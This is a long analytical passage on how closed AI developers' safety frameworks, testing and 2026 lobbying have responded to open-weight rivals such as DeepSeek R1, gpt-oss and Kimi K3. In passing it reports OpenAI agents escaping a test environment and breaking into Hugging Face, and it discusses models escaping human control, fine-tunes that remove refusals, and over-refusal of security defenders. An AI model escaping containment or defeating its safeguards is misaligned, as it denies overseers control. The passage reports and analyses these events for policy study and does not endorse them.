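There are so few frontier developers that the study would have to run for years and cover many releases. Companies are unlikely to publish these records voluntarily, but a government body or independent auditor could collect them and release only the combined results.

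## How closed developers' safety policies respond to rivals

Closed developers keep most records of their testing and safety spending private, but the largest ones publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which tests, safeguards or delays. Several have reserved the right to take fewer precautions if a rival does. Their conduct since early 2025 is better evidence than these frameworks of whether open models have influenced them, although it is often unclear which rival a company was reacting to.

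### When a rival's model can lower a safeguard

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, compared their own models' risk with that of competitors' models.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company tracks whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself. If another frontier developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards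 stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

Any frontier developer can trigger this clause, whether its weights are open or closed, but an open-weight rival makes some of the conditions easier to meet. OpenAI can download the rival's model and test it, whereas it can only guess at much of what a closed rival does on its own servers. OpenAI can also easily claim that its safeguards are stronger than those of a model whose users can remove them. The condition about overall risk would then be the main restraint on OpenAI.

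OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lets the company treat a release as adding little risk of misuse if another "publicly available" model, open or closed, is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. An internal governance body must still find the remaining risk acceptable. For the most dangerous capabilities, the framework also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when a rival's model has affected its decision. A separate paper, *Google DeepMind's Frontier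 Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The company can also protect a model less strongly against theft if a public model with similar capabilities has weaker security. Open-weight rivals matter more here than closed ones because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. The thief might still want to steal it if the alternative runs only on another company's servers.

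Google DeepMind does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors it considers before releasing models that greatly speed up AI research. This is sensible because one company's dangerous model does not make another's harmless. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second model like it would roughly double the total risk.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

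Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

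Anthropic had also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, the London nonprofit where Williams and colleagues work. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether this commitment had ever meant pausing while rivals carried on.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to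 do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's new policy is firmer than the old one in some respects. The company now says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do, so an open model released without such protections would not justify relaxing them. But Anthropic no longer promises to follow all of its own recommendations for the industry if others ignore them.

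Anthropic can also go ahead with a model when the industry-wide risk is high, by arguing that its models add relatively little to risks that other systems unavoidably pose. It must publish an analysis of how its models compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve.

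Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors do have one, it promises to delay until its own precautions match theirs, but only if there is strong evidence that every one of them can make a convincing case for safety.

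A capable open-weight developer could release Anthropic from both promises. If the developer were close behind, Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead. If the developer also published its model's weights, it would struggle to show that nobody would modify the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy would then not require it to pause, although Anthropic has made clear since version 3.1 of the policy that it could still choose to.

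### Small steps and a moving baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two ways companies can measure added risk, either against a fixed point in the past or against whatever is available now. The problem with the second baseline is that every release changes it.

The ratchet objection, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem, is that small increases in risk can compound. Suppose AI models currently create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and companies accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release could raise the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.21%, the tenth to 2.6%, and the twentieth to 6.7%. If companies measured every release against the original 1%, they would have to stop at 1.1%. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which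 one company drops its safeguards and several others immediately do the same.

A rise in baseline risk is harder to reverse when an open release causes it. A closed developer that relaxes a safeguard can later restore it, and the baseline can then fall again, but published weights can't be recalled, so the added risk remains until society finds another defence.

Some parts of the companies' policies use fixed baselines. Anthropic defines its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons by comparison with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps with misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI. A dangerous model therefore still counts as dangerous after rivals catch up, and the rivals' progress affects only which safeguards the company requires.

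Under Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other.

The standard reply to the ratchet objection is that withholding what people can already get protects nobody, as the formal models of withholding imply. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that AI models often refused requests from people who defend computer systems.

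AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) added that banks, security companies and suppliers of dangerous materials, not just AI developers, can prevent misuse. It also argued that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That claim is out of date for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

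Williams and colleagues agree that relaxing a safeguard can sometimes be harmless, but only under conditions that often don't hold. Criminals would have to know about an unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. A fraudster who already uses a popular chatbot may not know which open model to try, or may lack the hardware to run it.

The reply is even less convincing for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a model's bad medical advice seriously injures one user in a million each month. An open model with 10 million users would cause 10 injuries a month. If a closed developer with 500 million users relaxed its safeguards to the same level, its model would cause another 500, regardless of how many people could already download the open model.

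The reply is strongest when a closed developer is deciding how to protect a model against skilled attackers who already have an equivalent model. The developer should still check whether those attackers have one, and should measure total risk from a fixed date. Otherwise, a series of reasonable decisions could leave everyone much worse off.

Courts might also discourage companies from relaxing safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that removes a protection it had adopted would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk. In some jurisdictions, a company can be liable for contributing to a harm even if other companies' actions would have been enough to cause it.

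Comparison with rivals can raise standards too. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, though it would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median framework 21% for how it treats risks, but a framework that combined the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could learn a lot from one another. It also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether rivals influenced the changes.

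### OpenAI tests its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI had to apply this kind of comparison to an open model of its own, gpt-oss. Under its framework, releasing weights calls for a new review, and testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might. The company postponed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

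Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises that involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. The altered model still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas.

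*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not substantially advance the frontier.

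OpenAI clearly took existing open models into account, because it tested them alongside its own, but they may not have determined its decision to release. The altered model stayed below the High threshold, so OpenAI's rules would probably have allowed the release even if no similar open model had existed. AI Frontiers suggests that a comparison with closed models also supported the release, because gpt-oss was less capable than the leading closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

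There is stronger evidence that open rivals led OpenAI to publish a model's weights, since Altman called for a new open-source strategy within days of R1's release. Publishing the weights gave OpenAI a reason to run extra safety tests, because it could not recall them afterward.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI's comparison used "a moving target" and had no external oversight. Once gpt-oss was out, other developers could include it in their own baseline. People produced hundreds of versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused dangerous requests, a kind of change OpenAI had anticipated in its tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, so they do not seem to have followed OpenAI's example.

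### What changed after DeepSeek's R1

Altman's promise to bring some releases forward is the clearest reaction to R1 by a closed developer, but it is hard to identify a release that OpenAI brought forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1, but it had announced in December that it planned to do so around the end of January.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to compete. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

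The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that reviews had become much shorter since the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost two years before R1, so reviews may have started getting shorter well before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI throughout this period. The reports are moderate evidence that competition in general shortened testing, but only weak evidence that open weights did.

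DeepSeek cannot have been the original reason for the rival clauses, because Anthropic introduced one in October 2024, three months before R1's release. But the timing of the later clauses also suggests that R1 may have influenced them. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause in April. Google DeepMind removed its line in September but kept other comparisons with rivals.

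OpenAI made other changes in April 2025 that probably had little to do with rivals. For example, it stopped requiring tests for political persuasion and disinformation, explaining that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both this decision and the rival clause.

There is also little evidence that open models led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The company blamed competitors as a whole, and its closest competitors were closed developers. Kimi K3, the open model that came nearest to the frontier that summer, was not released until five months later.

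### Restricted models for hacking

Open models improved quickly in 2026, but closed developers released some of their best hacking models more cautiously than earlier ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capability, and it delayed the release.

Days later, OpenAI gave approved defenders access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" as such capabilities spread. This explanation is fairly good evidence that OpenAI wanted defenders to have the model before attackers caught up, but it does not show whether OpenAI was responding to open weights in particular. An expected open rival would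 narrow the window, but so would a closed rival with weak safeguards or a criminal with a stolen account.

OpenAI also slowed its own research. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

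This announcement came only three weeks after the release of Kimi K3's weights, so OpenAI was accepting what it described as great cost and delay just after an open model had come close to the frontier. This is good evidence against a simple version of the racing prediction, in which a strong open release always makes closed developers hurry. It is not evidence that K3 made OpenAI more careful, since the company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results, and might have paused for longer without K3.

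The episode also shows that written policies can fall behind events. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical capability and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

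If the UK AI Security Institute's four-to-seven-month lag for hacking also applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November. This projection is based on earlier releases and could easily be wrong. Restricted access to Mythos Preview may have slowed open developers by leaving them less of its output to learn from. It also makes the real lag harder to measure, because most outside researchers cannot run the model for comparison.

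### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially useful for distillation, because a new model trained on it can learn from worked solutions as well as final answers. Closed developers therefore have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and its plans to monitor the reasoning. DeepSeek then showed R1's reasoning in full. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said that showing all of the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation", but that users wanted to see more. A few days later, in February 2025, OpenAI started showing users a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the original text.

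The evidence that R1 encouraged this partial disclosure is fairly strong, because the change came quickly and Altman credited R1 with changing the company's mind. There is much less evidence that open-weight rivals caused OpenAI to hide the reasoning in the first place. OpenAI did so four months before R1, and a closed competitor could also have copied the reasoning, though a copy with open weights would be more dangerous.

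Hiding a model's reasoning makes outside safety checks harder. OpenAI's monitoring system examines a model's available reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. An outside researcher who sees only a rewritten version of the reasoning cannot check the original for the same signs. Researchers can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model on their own computers, but what they learn may not apply to a closed one.

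Anthropic faces a similar conflict between secrecy and scrutiny in its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and how it manages them. It can remove details of its training methods from the public version to protect its intellectual property, but since July 2026 it has had to disclose that it removed something. If the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research, and the missing information would prevent a reasonable researcher from judging the risk, Anthropic must arrange a full external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

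Anthropic has treated distillation as a safety problem, at least for dangerous models. Until October 2024, its policy required protection against distillation even for less capable models. It dropped that requirement because models at that level lacked potentially harmful capabilities.

A company worried about profits would want to prevent copying much earlier, as soon as its model was good enough to attract customers. The same measures can protect both profits and safety. Closing suspicious accounts, for example, can stop a competitor from collecting outputs and a criminal from planning an attack. Hiding a model's reasoning is harder to justify on safety grounds when independent evaluators can't see it either. A closed developer could show them the full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, which would give competitors very little to copy.

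## What closed developers asked of governments in 2026

A company's lobbying can show what it expects to gain from a rule, but that evidence is weak when the rule would make the public safer and the company richer. A closed developer that asks for limits on open models might fear a disaster, a loss of customers or both, and would make much the same arguments in each case. Its position is more informative if it would cost the company money, or if the company took it before a competing open model appeared.

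### The July letter

Kimi K3's debut in July 2026 made open weights an urgent question in Washington. Anthropic referred to reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

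On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, push prices down, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thought open models might still be safer overall, because outsiders can find and fix their faults and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also asked the government to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws rather than broad limits on distillation.

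Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that runs open models, Microsoft and Hugging Face host them, and Meta and Mistral publish them. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence about whether open models are safe, although their financial interests don't make their arguments wrong.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first 25 signatories, but OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 corporate signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 273, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

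OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models and about distillation. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models and manage their risks. OpenAI could sign the letter and keep this position, because the letter supports evaluation and does not discuss whether it should be compulsory. OpenAI also had an open model of its own, gpt-oss, so it gave up little by signing. Its signature is therefore poor evidence that it had stopped seeing open models as a threat.

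### Anthropic's position

Anthropic published its own position on 27 July, under Amodei's name. He rejected a ban on open weights and asked for three other measures:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which Amodei said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
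- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend).

Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the US and use it for military superiority or repression. This worry did not depend on whether the government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. His second worry was misuse and poor alignment. He thought open models might be riskier in these respects because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

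He agreed with the letter that open models widen access and give customers more control, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions case by case. He allowed that some capable open models might pass, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

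### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argued that safety rules could entrench the largest AI companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. He also accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

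This is a good argument against the ban. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, used similar reasoning against closed developers. Krikorian pointed out that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears can use a foreign open model instead. An American testing law has the same weakness. Amodei accepted this, writing that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it.

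The capture charge is easier to judge for each proposal separately, by asking who would pay.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on Anthropic's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on US companies using Chinese open models | American customers and hosts | Higher |
| Tighter chip controls | Chip sellers and Chinese developers | Higher, if Chinese rivals fall behind |
| Action against distillation | Developers that train on closed models' outputs | Higher |
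| Mandatory testing of the most capable models | Developers of those models, including Anthropic | Lower, unless it also delays rivals |

Anthropic opposed the measure that would have protected it most directly. This is only moderate evidence in its favour, because critics were already accusing it of wanting a ban. The requests on chips and distillation fit both explanations, since they could slow an authoritarian rival, as Amodei hopes, and would also protect Anthropic's economic rent. Axios reported that supporters of open models also worried that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models whose makers had not copied anyone.

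Mandatory testing is the hardest request to classify. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so Anthropic would be among the first to pay for testing. But a fixed cost is a greater burden on companies with less revenue. If testing cost $20 million, it would take 0.5% of the revenue from a model that earns $4 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million.

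Mandatory testing could also give a closed developer more time without competition. Suppose it earns an extra $100 million for each month in which no open model matches its own, and an open rival finishes an equally good model six months after it does. If the closed developer tests for three months and the rival releases immediately, the closed developer has three months alone on the market, worth $300 million. If a law makes the rival test for three months too, the closed developer has six months alone, worth $600 million.

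If the law cannot cover the rival, a developer that would have tested anyway gains nothing from the law, and one that would have skipped testing loses $300 million. A careful developer therefore has a financial reason to want a rule that covers everyone, as the DNA companies that already screened their orders did.

The same test can also be harder for an open model to pass. A closed developer can add classifiers and watch for suspicious accounts, but an open developer has to assume that someone will remove its model's built-in protections. Above some level of capability, a strict test could amount to a ban on open weights even if the law never mentioned them. That would still be good policy if the models were too dangerous to publish. But closed developers would benefit from a test that exaggerated the danger, so they shouldn't set the passing mark.

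Gold thinks AI companies would inevitably write the rules, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. Gold also expects each new incident to add requirements that only large companies can afford. This is a real danger, but it applies less to Amodei's idea of independent testers than to rules that companies enforce on themselves. Gold's alternative, the proposed law on publishing weights, also has a gap because it exempts internal models, so a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one.

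### From "Pacing the Frontier" to Amodei's September essay

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic published its position, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

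Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the statement and a tally of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with other laboratories and "the open-source community". Meta's chief scientist signed too, four days after Meta signed the letter on open weights. Supporting open models is evidently compatible with preparing for a slowdown, at least while nobody has to specify which models would slow down.

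The statement does not mention open weights. The signers Mowshowitz quotes were mostly worried about competition between companies and countries, and about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed a week earlier. The break-in also affected Altman, who said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI destroying humanity, criticised the statement for playing down that risk.

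Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for an immediate slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and more capable agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
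2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The later steps attracted more suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions. Nvidia's chief executive, who had promoted the open-weights letter, by contrast advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic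 Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also had a commercial interest, since faster development sells more chips.

### Could a slowdown hold if open developers kept going?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels. Closed developers could not gain that time on their own if open developers were only a few months behind and able to advance independently, because a pause would then delay a capability by those few months at most. Closed developers would also lose their lead during a long pause, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that never slows down can make a company keep racing when it would otherwise have cooperated.

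A slowdown therefore needs some way to slow open developers too, though they might slow down anyway. The essay *America First* argues that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too, if much of their progress depends on the American frontier. It adds that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much.

Slowing only public releases would benefit closed developers, since competitors would have less to copy while the developers' own research continued. It would do much less for safety. Slower releases would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because those agents escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI. A useful agreement would have to limit what companies train and run internally, which is why the evaluators in Amodei's plan are important.

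Amodei's other answer is to limit Chinese developers' computing power. The September essay also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). These controls could slow developers that American law cannot reach. But Amodei also wants China to join a global agreement, and China's commerce ministry responded to the essay with hostility. The US would be asking China to accept a slowdown while trying to keep it behind, which gives China little reason to agree unless it fears the technology itself.

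Leavy (2026) warned in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Anthropic's plan would help China. This objection is strong against a slowdown by American companies alone but weaker against one that China joins and others can verify. Anthropic had said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this condition, along with Anthropic's warning that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

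AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who watch over employees' shoulders could already verify limits such as a ban on AI doing research autonomously. These inspectors might learn trade secrets, but an open developer has less to lose from this because it intends to publish its weights anyway. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification methods before anyone needs them.

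Open weights would complicate an agreement even if every major developer signed it. People outside the agreement could continue training from the last published model, and inspectors would not know who they were. Few of them could afford a frontier training run, so the agreement might hold for a while. It would become less secure as published models improved and training methods became cheaper.

### Did open rivals make closed developers favour binding rules?

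Anthropic began supporting regulation well before Kimi K3. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", as Krikorian recalls, and in 2025 Anthropic supported state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. On 10 June 2026, five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and for government power to block dangerous ones. He compared this to aircraft regulation, and gave the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview as the main reason for acting now.

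K3 therefore cannot have caused the request for mandatory testing. Krikorian suggested that the loudest safety arguments came as models became cheap, which fits the timing of the public dispute better than that of Anthropic's proposals. Earlier open models could still have influenced Anthropic, since DeepSeek had come close to the frontier in January 2025.

Open competition may have had more effect on views about whom the rules should cover. The June essay did not mention distillation, although Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had consistently supported action against it. He also changed his description of the models that needed testing, from those above a computing threshold to all "sufficiently capable" ones. A distilled model can be strong without using much computing power, so the new wording would cover some open rivals that the old wording might miss. The new wording is also more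 sensible if the aim is to prevent harm.

OpenAI faced the same open-weight competitors as Anthropic but supported weaker requirements. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these provisions, according to Axios. If competition from open-weight models were the main reason for supporting binding rules, the two companies would probably have taken more similar positions.

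By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that included limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Open rivals have probably made closed developers more eager for any such rules to apply to everyone, but there is little sign that they created the demand for rules. The best evidence that Anthropic wanted more than protection from competitors is its decision to admit outside evaluators, because it took on that burden without waiting for a law to impose it on other developers. OpenAI matched the commitment the same day.

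## Who does the safety work on released weights

The testing law that Amodei wants would require anyone who trains a powerful model to show that it is safe. Without such a law, the people who publish, host, adapt and use open weights have to divide the safety work among themselves, and some of it may not get done. If the prediction of shifted responsibility is right, open developers will leave much of this work to others, and closed developers will then do less safety work themselves.

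The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share work of this kind. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked at pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals whose users had kept them in good condition, sometimes for centuries, without a government or a single owner taking over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. Four are especially relevant to open weights:

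- Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and what they may take.
- Monitoring: the users, or people who answer to them, check that others follow the rules.
- Graduated sanctions: a small first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
- A say in the rules: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.

Downloading open-weight models doesn't use them up, but they are still a commons that needs upkeep. Someone has to test the models, find their faults and make better versions, and there may be too little of this work. The commons can also lose users' trust. If a host carries many tampered models, careful users have to check everything they download. If someone used one open model in a serious attack, governments might restrict them all. Casper and colleagues cite the risk of such a backlash as one reason to invest in safeguards.

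### Licences, hosts and shared tools

Licences set the formal limits on how released weights may be used, and they leave a lot of room for misuse. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Under Moonshot's own licence for Kimi K3, as TechInformed describes it, some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display its branding. These conditions protect Moonshot's income and reputation, but they don't apply to internal use, so a criminal who ran the model privately would not have to meet them.

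Other licences forbid harmful uses, but somebody has to notice when people break them. Nobody sees what a person does with a model on a private computer, whereas Ostrom's irrigators could easily see a neighbour taking water out of turn because they were nearby, waiting for their turn.

Hugging Face can see what people upload, but Casper and colleagues report that hosts like it can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Knowing which models descend from which would help, but thousands of new models may arrive every day, and current methods compare models in pairs, which means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 models.

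A host can apply sanctions in steps, such as putting a warning on a model, limiting who may download it, removing it or closing the uploader's account. Someone who loses an account still has the weights and can move to another site. The developer could sue that person for breaking the licence, if it could find them and thought the case worth the cost. A user who is merely careless faces almost no penalty between losing an account and being sued.

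Users also have little formal say in the rules, because developers write the licences and hosts write their own policies. They have more influence through their choice of model, since they can switch easily. This influence can work against safety, because users who dislike refusals can choose models that refuse less, which gives developers who want to be popular a reason to reduce refusals.

Shared safety tools give users more control. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital and a games company could use it with different rules. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published similar classifiers to go with their models. These tools can save careful businesses a lot of money, but other users can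 leave them out.

Someone also has to maintain free filters, and the companies that use them may each expect the others to pay for it, as companies did with OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Volunteers may not do the work either, since they have generally spent little time on security.

The open-weight collective therefore comes closest to meeting Ostrom's conditions when models are on hosting sites or used by businesses that want to be careful. It barely meets them when models run on private computers, where misuse is hardest to see.

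### What open developers report

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular models from 2025 to find out which precautions open developers take. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released such models that year, and took the most downloaded model from each.

| Precaution | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | 6 of 10 |
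| Testing what the model can do after someone tampers with it | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Making copies and modified versions easier to trace | 0 of 10 |

The only model with tampering tests was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some developers may have taken precautions without mentioning them, and some of the methods do not work well yet. The six mentions of training data range from a sentence or two to a whole section, and some cover only the later stages of training.

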